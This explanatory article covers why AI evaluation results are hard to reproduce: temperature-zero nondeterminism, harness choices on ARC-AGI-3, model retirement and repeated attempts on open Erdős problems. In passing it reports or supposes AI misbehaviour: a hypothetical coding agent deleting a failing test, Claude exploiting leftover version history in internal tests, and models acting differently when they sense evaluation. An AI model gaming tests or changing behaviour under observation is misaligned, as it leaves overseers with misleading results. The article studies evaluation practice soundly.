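# Whether AI evaluations can reproduce the conditions of earlier failures or successes

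## What it means to reproduce an AI system's behaviour

Reproducing an AI system's behaviour means getting the system to repeat something it did before, such as solving a hard problem, helping with a request it should have refused, or deleting a file nobody asked it to delete. Developers' safety teams, government institutes and academic groups do this to find out whether a result was a fluke, how often to expect it, and whether a later update to the system has changed the behaviour. The work is like repeating an experiment in any other science, except that most AI systems give varying answers to the same input. Many also now act on files, websites and other people's computers, so the original situation may no longer exist.

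### Where the variation comes from

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given all the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them. That token joins the text, and the cycle starts again. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. If token *i* has the score *z_i*, its probability at temperature *T* is

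p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

If two candidate tokens have a 60% and a 40% chance of being chosen at temperature 1, their chances at temperature 0.5 are about 69% and 31%. At temperature 0, the software always chooses the most likely token.

Small chances of sampling a different token add up quickly. Even if the most likely token had a 99% chance at every step, a 500-token answer would contain only the most likely tokens in fewer than 1% of runs (0.99 to the power 500). One different token can also change the rest of the answer, because every later token depends on it.

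An AI agent adds tools and an environment to the model. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines an agent as a system that pursues goals autonomously, uses tools such as a web browser or a code executor, and makes successive decisions in a loop. The harness (some evaluators say "scaffold") is the software around the model in a test, which feeds it tasks, manages its context and tools, and records its answers. Each tool call can change a file or a database, and the result comes back to the model as more text. An early difference between two runs therefore changes both what the model reads next and the environment it works in. A trajectory is the full record of one run, including its messages, reasoning, tool calls and tool results.

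### The conditions of a result

The conditions of a result are everything that can affect it, starting with the model version. Commercial developers update their models often, and even a dated version name gives limited assurance that the model has not changed. OpenAI says it will not change a pinned version in ways that affect its outputs, but in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) note that nobody has yet shown how far this holds in practice.

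Sampling settings also affect a system's behaviour. They include temperature, the cut-offs that exclude unlikely tokens and, for models that reason before they answer, the amount of reasoning. Evaluators often use their software's default settings, which can vary. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, looks at four public implementations of GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. The four implementations have default temperatures of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.

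The hardware and software used to run a model also affect its behaviour. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, outputs vary somewhat even at temperature zero, partly because providers process many users' requests in batches. Companies that host the same openly released model may store its numbers at lower precision or cut long answers short. In Epoch AI's tests, one host never received the reasoning-effort setting from the intermediary service, so the model performed the same at all three levels.

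The text the model sees includes the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and the whole conversation so far. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, cite a finding that prompt formatting alone can shift accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, which is an extreme case. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for one recent reasoning model on GPQA-Diamond, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, no more than they varied with a single implementation. Wording still matters a good deal in agent tasks.

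For agents, the tools and the state of the outside world are also conditions. Epoch AI reports that switching the harness on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software bugs, changed the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes an experiment that kept the model, harness and tasks fixed and varied only the computing resources allowed for each task. Scores differed by 6 percentage points between the tightest and loosest limits. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes internal tests in which Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the version history left by previous attempts.

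The behaviour of other agents and people is harder to keep constant. Some tests use a second model to play a customer, and the choice of that model can noticeably change the score. Outside a test, the other parties are real users or agents running at the same time, and an evaluator can rarely get them to act exactly as they did before.

Safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, may be on or off during a test. If the filters are off, the measured failure rate applies to the model alone, not to the combination of model and filters that customers use.

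The way responses are scored can change a result even when the model's behaviour stays the same. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on a test called CORE-Bench. Anthropic then found, among other faults, that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". After repairs to the test and a switch to a less restrictive harness, the score was 95%. Many tests use a language model to judge whether a response shows the behaviour in question, and these judges can be inconsistent. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) reports that one model judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items at temperature zero. Choices made when analysing the scores can also affect the results. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), an audit by researchers of their own ranking of eight model variants, found that some results depended on undocumented choices, such as how long to wait before classing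 a slow model as unavailable.

The number of attempts changes what a score means. An agent that completes a task in 75% of attempts has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts (pass@3), but a 42% chance of succeeding all three times. The effect of sampling temperature also depends on the number of attempts. The RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* points out that a higher temperature can lower the score for a single attempt and raise it for a hundred.

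Finally, it matters whether the model believes it is being tested, because this belief, called evaluation awareness, may change its behaviour. A model may pick up on the cues without mentioning them, so reading its reasoning is not enough to rule out evaluation awareness. Researchers have other ways to measure it.

### The same output, the same rate, the same conclusion

No repeat restores all of these conditions perfectly, so it helps to know what has to match. Suppose a coding agent, unable to fix a bug, deletes the test that exposes it. An evaluator might want the same output, with the same commands in the same order. Or she might want the same rate, so that if the agent deleted tests in 5% of runs last month, it does so in about 5% now. Or she might want to reach the same conclusion, such as that this agent tampers with tests when it gets stuck. New runs could support that conclusion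 even if the agent now rewrites the test instead of deleting it.

Running an AI system again under the same conditions may not reproduce its earlier results. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) gave six models one data-analysis task under two prompts and four temperatures, ten times per combination, for 480 attempts in all. The results varied considerably even among attempts with the same model, prompt and temperature. Cui and Alexander advise users to run such an analysis several times and look at the spread of results.

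An AI system's conclusions vary less than its wording from run to run, but they do vary. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents judged three times, on identical data, whether the financial returns in a dataset were predictable. When the data held no real pattern, all three verdicts matched for 80% of datasets with one model, 85% with a second and 70% with a third. Each figure comes from only 20 datasets, too few to rank the models reliably. With a fourth, smaller model, the verdicts matched for 45% of datasets with no real pattern and 15% of those with a faint one.

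The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing, has standard terms for repeated work, based on who repeats it and with what materials. In ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging*, repeatability means that researchers can reliably repeat their own result. Reproducibility means that an independent group can get the result using the original authors' materials, such as their code and data. Replicability means that an independent group can get it with materials it developed itself. Any of the three aims can go with any of these terms. For example, a team might repeat its own test and aim only for the same rate. Version 1.0 of the document asks for agreement within a tolerance suited to the type of experiment, rather than identical results, and says that differences should not change a paper's main claims.

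*The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020) offers a closer parallel to the three aims. It distinguishes experiments that produce the same outcome, those where only the analysis and interpretation stay the same, and those where only the final conclusion does. The second category loosely matches the aim of reproducing the same rate, because the individual answers differ but the same analysis of them leads to the same interpretation.

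Researchers define "reproducibility" and "replicability" inconsistently. ACM swapped its definitions of the two words in 2020 to match other sciences (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020). *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) defines replicability as getting the same results from the same data, code and model, which is close to what ACM now calls reproducibility. Studies that use commercial models are hard to classify under either scheme. Angermeir and colleagues tried to repeat 18 published software-engineering studies that used OpenAI models. Only five were complete enough to run, and none fully reproduced. Because the models had changed and the materials were imperfect, the attempt met neither ACM definition, and Angermeir and colleagues used the two words interchangeably. Stating which conditions stayed fixed is more useful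 than applying either label.

### Rerun, replay and resampling

With an agent, an evaluator also has to choose where to start. A rerun starts the task from the beginning. A replay restores the recorded opening of a trajectory (the prefix), along with the state of the environment where possible, and continues the run from there. Resampling generates a new response to the same prefix, with the same model or a different one. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) compares reruns and replays on failures in multi-agent systems (the "resample" in its title means a full rerun).

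The failure rate an evaluator measures depends on where the runs start. Suppose 10% of runs reach a point where the agent has exhausted its honest options, and the agent deletes the test in half of those. Reruns from the beginning will show the failure 5% of the time, which is how often a user should expect it. Replays from that point will show it 50% of the time, which is how often the agent deletes the test once it has run out of honest options. Replays need fewer runs to study a known failure, because each one starts at the point where the failure can occur, but they cannot show how often agents reach that point.

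### Twenty clean repeats

Suppose an engineer changes the agent's instructions to prevent the 5% failure, then reruns the task 20 times and sees no deleted tests. If the change did nothing, each run still had a 95% chance of going well, so the chance that all 20 would is 0.95 to the power 20, or about 36%. Twenty clean runs therefore don't show that the failure is fixed, even if each one faithfully repeats the original conditions. She would need 59 clean runs before the chance of getting them without a fix fell below 5%.

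The clean runs are some evidence that the change worked. If she thought beforehand that the change was equally likely to have removed the failure entirely or to have left it at 5%, she should now put the probability of a real fix at about 74%. That may be enough for a minor bug, but it is weak assurance if the failure is dangerous.

All of this assumes that the runs are independent and that the repeat restored the conditions that produced the failure, and either assumption may be wrong. Twenty runs on a machine with the same leftover files are closer to one observation than to twenty. If the agent deletes tests only when a deadline appears in the conversation, a thousand runs without the deadline will not reproduce the failure.

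### Why it matters

Developers and their customers use test results to decide which models to release and deploy, but a result that depends on an unrecorded condition does not reliably predict how a model will behave for users. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes. But NIST, the US standards agency, described consistent practices for this as "only beginning to emerge" in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, published in January 2026.

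Outcomes vary by chance, so 20 runs without a failure prove little, and a failed run that succeeds after a repair might have succeeded without it. Tests of repairs therefore need a control. The usual one is a no-op replay, in which the evaluator restores the prefix, changes nothing and lets the run continue. *MASIF* (2026) used it on seven set-ups of cooperating agents. In one, which solved maths problems, 42.1% of failed runs succeeded on a replay with no repair, and the repair brought no clear further benefit. The repair did help in four of the others.

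Comparisons between models are less reliable when the test conditions change along with the model. According to *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, Anthropic changed its method for SWE-bench Verified in nearly every release after Claude 3.7, varying the number of tasks, the tools, whether reasoning was on, and whether the score averaged 5 attempts or 25. Some of the difference in scores between two of those releases may therefore come from the method. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of under 3 percentage points on agent tests until the set-ups are documented and matched.

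Eight cases follow. The first is a single prompt, sent a thousand times at temperature zero. The next four are the successes of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a puzzle benchmark and on open mathematical problems, published jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules), failed agent runs replayed from their logs, and two real incidents at OpenAI. The last three are tests that evaluators can run only once, forecasts of a new model's failures from replayed conversations, and estimates of failures too rare to have appeared in any test.

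## Repeating one prompt: a thousand runs at temperature zero

A single prompt at temperature zero should be the easiest thing to repeat. There are no tools or files to restore, and the software always picks the most likely token, so chance should play no part. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes the company's attempt to do this.

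The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, Alibaba's openly released model, and let each answer run to 1,000 tokens. It got 80 different answers. The most common one came up 78 times, so two answers picked at random had less than an 8% chance of matching. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to and including Feynman's date of birth. At the 103rd token, 992 answers continued with his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". After the lab changed how its software adds numbers, all 1,000 answers were identical.

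Whether the first 1,000 runs reproduced each other depends on what the evaluator wanted to match. The runs produced 80 different texts, but they all agreed on where Feynman was born, since Queens is part of New York City.

### From rounding to different words

Computers store the numbers in a language model to a limited precision and round the result of each addition, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1230 + 4, it gets 1234, which rounds to 1230, and adding the second 4 gives 1230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1230 + 8 is 1238, which rounds to 1240. Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers whose true sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

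A model's token scores come from a very large number of such sums, so they too depend slightly on the order. Models usually run on a GPU, a processor with many cores that work in parallel. The software that computes a model's next token generally avoids adding up partial results in whatever order the cores finish, and repeating the same matrix multiplication on a GPU gives results that match to the last bit. The lab therefore argues that differences in the cores' timing, a common explanation for why the order changes between two runs of the same prompt, do not explain it for language models.

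The batch does change between runs, because a server processes many users' requests together and the size of each batch depends on how busy the server is. When the batch is large, each core can add up one request's sum from start to finish. When it is small, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum into pieces, spreads them over several cores and then adds the subtotals. This changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. The server would give the same answers to exactly the same set of requests, but no user controls what everyone else sends. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), about a widely used program for serving models, also names varying batch sizes as the largest source of the variation.

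The rounding differences are tiny and don't change most tokens, because the top candidate is well ahead. But when two candidates are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one comes first, and the two answers diverge from that point.

Longer answers are more likely to diverge. If each token had a 0.1% chance of diverging from a reference answer, about 90% of 100-token answers would match the reference throughout, but only 37% of 1,000-token answers would (0.999 to the power 1,000). At 10,000 tokens, a length that a model can easily reach when it reasons before answering, fewer than 1 in 20,000 would match. In the Feynman experiment, the most common text accounted for 7.8% of the runs, which implies an average 0.26% chance per token of diverging from it. The risk was uneven, as no run diverged in the first 102 tokens and eight diverged at the 103rd.

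### The remedy and its cost

The lab's remedy is to make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property it calls batch invariance. Three operations in a language model involve long sums and needed changes. For two of them, normalisation and matrix multiplication, the software only has to divide up the work the same way every time, even when another way would be faster for a small batch. The lab's matrix multiplication ran about 20% slower than Nvidia's standard library.

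The third operation, attention, combines information from all the earlier tokens in the text. Its sums grow with the length of the text, and splitting them is often the only way to keep the chip busy. The usual software splits each sum into equal pieces but varies how many, so 1,000 tokens might become four pieces of 250 one time and two of 500 another. The lab instead fixed the size of the pieces, so a sum over 1,000 tokens always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

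In a speed test with a smaller model on one GPU, the ordinary software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42, about 60% longer than the ordinary software. The lab says it put little effort into optimising the code. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, reports that deterministic serving reduced throughput by roughly 33%.

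That tradeoff may be acceptable for a test, but only whoever runs the server can choose to make it. Didenko and colleagues note that hosted models currently come with no guarantee of determinism. The lab's method also isn't guaranteed to give the same answer on a different chip or software version, so an evaluator who wants to repeat a run a year later has to preserve the original chip and software as well.

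### How much the noise matters for scores

Comparing texts shows that something changed, but not how close the other tokens came to being chosen. In *Beyond Reproducibility* (January 2026), Fu, Martínez and colleagues compared token probabilities instead. They ran four open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on four chips, three from Nvidia and one from Huawei. They used ten questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and ran them in batches with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other questions. They did 50 runs for each configuration and compared the probabilities up to the first token at which any run diverged, so that the preceding text was the same in every run.

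Among the ten most likely tokens at each step, about 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01% over the 50 runs, and about 1% varied by 5% or more. The large changes were almost all in probabilities between roughly 0.2 and 0.8, although the underlying scores varied by similar amounts at all probability levels.

The reason lies in the formula that turns scores into probabilities. With only two candidates, the probability of the first at temperature 1 is

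p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_1 − z_2)))

and a small change in the gap between the scores changes *p* by about p(1 − p) times as much. If the gap grows by 0.1, a probability of 50% rises to 52.5%, while a probability of 99% rises only to about 99.1%. A token with almost no competition is therefore safe from rounding noise, and a close call isn't.

The variation grew with the size of the batch but was about the same on all four chips and for all four models. It was also about the same for four sizes of one model family, from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues conclude that differences between models on a benchmark are unlikely to come from differences in this noise. A model whose results vary more from run to run probably faces more close calls, or writes longer answers. This is a reasonable inference, but they didn't measure any benchmark scores, and they used only small models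 on single chips. Qwen3-235B is about 20 times the size of their largest model, and models of that size usually run on several chips at once, which may add variation of its own. (They also partly blame the scheduling of work on the GPU, the explanation that Thinking Machines Lab rejects. Their measurements stand either way.)

They also expect the noise to substantially affect text sampled at higher temperatures. This seems doubtful for the rate at which a behaviour occurs. If a token's probability varies independently between 48% and 52% from run to run, the token still appears in about half of the runs, with the same spread as if its probability had been exactly 50% every time, so an evaluator who counts how often a behaviour occurs would see no difference.

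The September 2026 audit *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* found much bigger problems at the level of conclusions. Eight models each broke every prompt down into its parts, such as rules and conditions, two to five times, and the audit scored how far each model's lists for the same prompt overlapped. Although most of the parts carried explicit labels that the models only had to copy, only 28% of the combinations of prompt and model gave the same list every time. Average overlap ranged from 39% for the worst model to 96% for the best.

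The audit then tested the ranking by redrawing the set of prompts at random 10,000 times, using the existing outputs, so that some prompts counted twice and others dropped out. The worst model, gpt-oss-120b, stayed last in 99% of the draws, but the top two each kept their places in only 68%, and the middle four in 27% to 48%. The top model's score was based on only three prompts. Some prompts had gone through more than one round of testing, and the audit also compared two equally defensible rules for which round to count. Switching rules changed the results for four of the eight models and moved the overall share of perfect repeats by 7 percentage points.

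These results are compatible with those of Fu and colleagues. The audit doesn't separate rounding noise from ordinary sampling, and one of its comparisons fits their account quite well. On the 18 prompts that both models completed, average overlap was 39% for gpt-oss-120b and 77% for the smaller gpt-oss-20b. If rounding noise doesn't depend on model size, a gap that large must have another cause. But the audit shows that removing the noise would not be enough to make a ranking trustworthy, because a 20-question benchmark would give different scores with a different 20 questions even if every answer were repeatable.

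### Models that change or disappear

Someone who runs an open model on her own machine can hold every condition of the Feynman experiment fixed. With a hosted model, she depends on the developer, who can change the model without changing its name. Chen, Zaharia and Zou studied drift in ChatGPT's behaviour in 2023, and developers still update models without renaming them. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made both models worse at understanding images. OpenAI's *Changelog* recommends rerunning any evaluations that involve images.

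OpenAI announced that fix. An evaluator would have trouble detecting an unannounced one because, as *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* points out, a silent revision looks the same from outside as random variation. Dated version names used to give some protection. GPT-5.5, for example, has a version dated 23 April 2026. But in October 2026, the list of models in OpenAI's *Create chat completion* gave only undated names for the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models. Another available name, "chat-latest", refers to whatever model ChatGPT is currently using, and OpenAI replaced that model on 7 October and again on 24 November.

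OpenAI has offered two partial remedies, a seed and a fingerprint. The seed is a number that fixes the random draws, though the probabilities still shift with the server's load. The fingerprint is a code that identifies the configuration of the servers. OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, a guide that still refers to models of the GPT-3.5 era, promises "(mostly) deterministic" outputs to users who keep the seed and all other parameters the same. The fingerprint changes when OpenAI changes the servers' configuration, which it says may happen a few times a year. Even if the seed, the other parameters and the fingerprint all match, there is a small chance of a different answer. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, is less optimistic. It calls some variation "not uncommon" even when the seed and the fingerprint match, and warns that variation increases with the permitted length of the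 output, as the arithmetic above would predict.

Users can't set the temperature of some of the newest models to zero. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* records that the company removed the setting from the October 2026 version of its API, the interface through which other software uses its models. Earlier versions of the API already rejected any non-default temperature for Claude 4.7 and later models. Outside evaluators therefore can't repeat the Feynman experiment on these models. As a shortcut, Fu and colleagues suggest doing a single run and estimating from its token probabilities how many close calls it contained. That isn't possible with GPT-6 Astra either, because it doesn't return token probabilities.

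Developers eventually withdraw their models. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice, after which requests to the model fail. On 30 September 2026 it announced the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it withdrew the model on 30 November. Claude Opus 4.5, the model with the two very different CORE-Bench scores, is due to follow on 22 January 2027. After that, nobody outside the company will be able to check either score through Anthropic's own API, though some cloud providers set their own retirement dates. OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-4, o1 and o4-mini, and 11 December for GPT-5 and o3.

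*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* collected its main measurements between 30 May and 11 June 2026. By 17 August, the provider had withdrawn four of the eight ranked models and ten of the fifteen mentioned in the study. Other researchers can still check most of the analysis because the study kept 293 raw outputs, not just summary scores. In their guidelines, Baltes and colleagues recommend keeping such records and including an open model as a baseline, which others can still run after the commercial models are withdrawn.

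In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it has released publicly or uses significantly internally, for at least as long as the company exists. The promise does not include public access, because the cost of serving models rises roughly in line with their number. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers therefore lose the ability to do comparative studies. The one exception so far is Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired in January 2026 but still offers to paying users of its chat service and to developers on request, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company has not committed to doing the same for every later model.

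Keeping the weights means that someone, perhaps Anthropic or an investigator with special access, could in principle check an old result. But without the original serving software, system prompt and safeguards, the old model might not behave as it did for its users.

### What exact repetition is good for

Exact repetition is most useful for finding out why something happened. Suppose an engineer edits a system prompt and gets a worse answer. If the old prompt always produces the same text, the edit must have caused the difference, although even a trivial edit can change the output when two tokens are almost equally likely. If the old prompt can produce any of 80 texts, the cause may be the server's load instead. To repeat an agent run exactly, she would also have to restore the random numbers that the tools and environment use, which is also a problem when replaying runs from logs.

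Exact reproducibility also helps in training. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and learns from their scores. The usual methods assume that the same model does both, but rounding makes the generating and learning models slightly different. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, scores collapsed partway through training unless the lab corrected for this mismatch. When the two models' computations matched exactly, training went smoothly without a correction.

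But a model can give the same wrong answer every time. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Mistral's large model answered slightly more consistently than its small one, but it found only 84% of the labelled parts, while the small model found 94%.

An evaluator also can't tell from a repeatable answer how often a model would give it under ordinary sampling. Didenko and colleagues cite a warning by the researcher Evan Miller against testing at temperature zero for this reason. If a model has a 60% chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly at temperature 1, it gets the question right every time at temperature zero, and at 40% it never does. This can bias the score and also make it less precise. If the model's chances of being right on a set of such questions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the variance between questions is 1/12 with many samples per question. At temperature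 zero, every question scores either 0 or 1 and the variance is 1/4, so the evaluator needs three times as many questions for the same precision, and running the same ones again won't help.

The thousand runs about Feynman have the same limitation. They split 992 to 8 between two continuations that must have been almost equally likely, or rounding could not have changed which one the model chose. At temperature 1, the split would presumably have been close to even. If the rarer continuation had been a dangerous instruction, it would have appeared in 0.8% of the test's answers, while users sampling at temperature 1 might have received it in nearly half of theirs.

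## Repeating a success: GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 and open mathematical problems

On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the model received two record scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, on the same set of puzzle games from the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, reported both in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It had tested Astra with two different harnesses, so anyone who wants to repeat the success has to choose a harness first.

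ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the goal and rules by exploring, and plan a solution. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no prior knowledge solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1% when the benchmark launched in March 2026.

The score depends on how many actions the model takes. If a person finishes a level in *h* actions and the model needs *a*, the model's score for that level is

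score = min(1, (h / a)²)

A model that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 therefore scores 1%, not 10%. Later levels carry more weight. The Decoder describes *h* as the result of the second-best of ten first-time players, but in September ARC Prize compared Astra with the median player who completed each level. If the second-best player needs 10 actions and the median player needs 15, a model that needs 15 scores 44% against the second-best player and 100% against the median player. If ARC Prize now uses the median for the scores as well, part of the improvement since March comes from the easier baseline.

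### What the second harness added

OpenAI had objected to the official harness before Astra came out. Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8%. After examining some of the attempts, OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

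OpenAI built a version that kept the reasoning and used compaction, which replaces the older parts of a long conversation with a summary. On the benchmark's public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

ARC Prize now uses two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness adds the memory features the developer designed for its own model. For Astra, these are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize ran Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

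| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

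The two headline scores were measured at different effort levels. At equal effort, the gap between the harnesses ranges from about 36 points at maximum effort to about 80 at low effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter harness than with maximum effort in the Standard one.

Oddly, Astra's score in the Standard column was twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. Perhaps a model that can't reason privately does more of its thinking in the visible notes, which this harness keeps.

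Better memory also made Astra more efficient. On the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.66 times as fast.

### Which claim each score supports

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, says that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, meaning that there is almost no room left to improve. A table compares Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, both from the Standard harness. OpenAI discloses in a footnote that it ran Astra with its own harness, which changes two settings to match real-world use. The comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% spread widely without that caveat, and TNW admits repeating it in its launch coverage.

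With the Standard harness, Astra still scored eight times as high as Sol. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a result for Opus 5 only at high effort, because the testing window was short. At that effort level, Astra scored 54.8% and Opus 5 scored 30.2%, so Astra still leads, but by much less than in OpenAI's table.

The 99.9% score is evidence of what Astra can do with the memory features that OpenAI uses in its own products. OpenAI makes a good argument for testing with these features. Customers don't use a model that forgets its reasoning after every move, so testing one would understate what the product can do. For anyone judging whether a model is dangerous, underestimating its abilities is worse than overestimating them.

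ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it allows like-for-like comparisons between developers, and because ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games under these conditions. ARC Prize defines AGI as a system able to learn any skill as efficiently as a human.

But giving every model the same interface doesn't guarantee equal treatment. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older kind of API that lacked features Claude's API had. If ARC Prize had done so, the common harness disadvantaged OpenAI's models more than Anthropic's.

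The usual worry about tailored harnesses is that their builders do part of the model's work. The Decoder reports that in a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-crafted harness scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. This worry applies much less to Astra's 99.9%, because retained reasoning and compaction contain no hints about any game, and ARC Prize measured the score on its semi-private games rather than the public ones.

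It applies more to a third set-up, PRO-LONG, in which Astra could write and run code. For one maze game, Astra built a solver, then added programs to handle combat and moving patrols. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the human testers had no such tools.

ARC Prize will now publish labeled results from both of its harnesses. It calls Astra a step change but doesn't claim it is AGI, partly because the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals. The fixed rules also make the games unusually easy to restore when repeating a test. The same actions always have the same effects, so variation between runs comes from the model and its harness.

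### One attempt or many

Outsiders also rarely know how many attempts a mathematical discovery took. In 2026, AI companies announced several solutions to open problems, usually without reporting the failed attempts. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) call these announcements "a numerator without a denominator", and they built a benchmark to supply the denominator.

Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogues problems posed by Paul Erdős, a prolific 20th-century mathematician. In August 2026, 652 of them were still open, and Bloom picked the 68 he considered most interesting and difficult. To solve one, a model has to prove or disprove it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The model gets one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access, only an offline collection of papers up to 2022. Epoch AI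 ran five models on all 68 problems. A pre-release version of Astra solved two, and the other four solved none.

Even the budget was hard to hold fixed. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices yet, so the harness calculated Astra's spending at Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that ran to the $300 limit had actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom later corrected for this by counting only solutions that cost at most $300 at the true prices, which excluded a third solution that had cost $405. But they couldn't correct the budget information Astra had used to pace its work. When it had actually spent $300, its budget tool showed about $140 remaining. They acknowledge that it might have behaved differently with the right figure.

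Epoch AI made further attempts with the same model, using larger budgets and different agent set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 problems. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI reports a total cost of over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run, and stresses that the extra attempts don't change the official score of 3%.

| Problem | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
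|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |

Problems 74 and 126 are the two solved in the official run. All ten solutions to these two cost less than $300, and every solution to the other three cost more. A second official run would therefore probably solve the same two problems and score 3% again.

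But Astra might not find the same proofs again. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom believe that the six solutions to problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, and that the four solutions to problem 126 also contain three. The two solutions to problem 1 seem to be essentially the same. On problems 74 and 126, Astra reproduced its conclusions very reliably but its arguments much less reliably.

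The two totals, 2 of 68 and 5 of 68, measure different things. The first counts successes in a single attempt, and the second counts problems that Astra solved at least once in several. If each attempt at a problem has a probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With *p* at 5%, one attempt will probably fail, but 40 attempts have an 87% chance of producing at least one solution. A report that says only that the model solved the problem doesn't distinguish it from a model that succeeds 87% of the time on its first attempt. The difference hardly matters for mathematics, since one correct proof is enough, but it matters a lot to a customer who wants to know what her $300 will buy.

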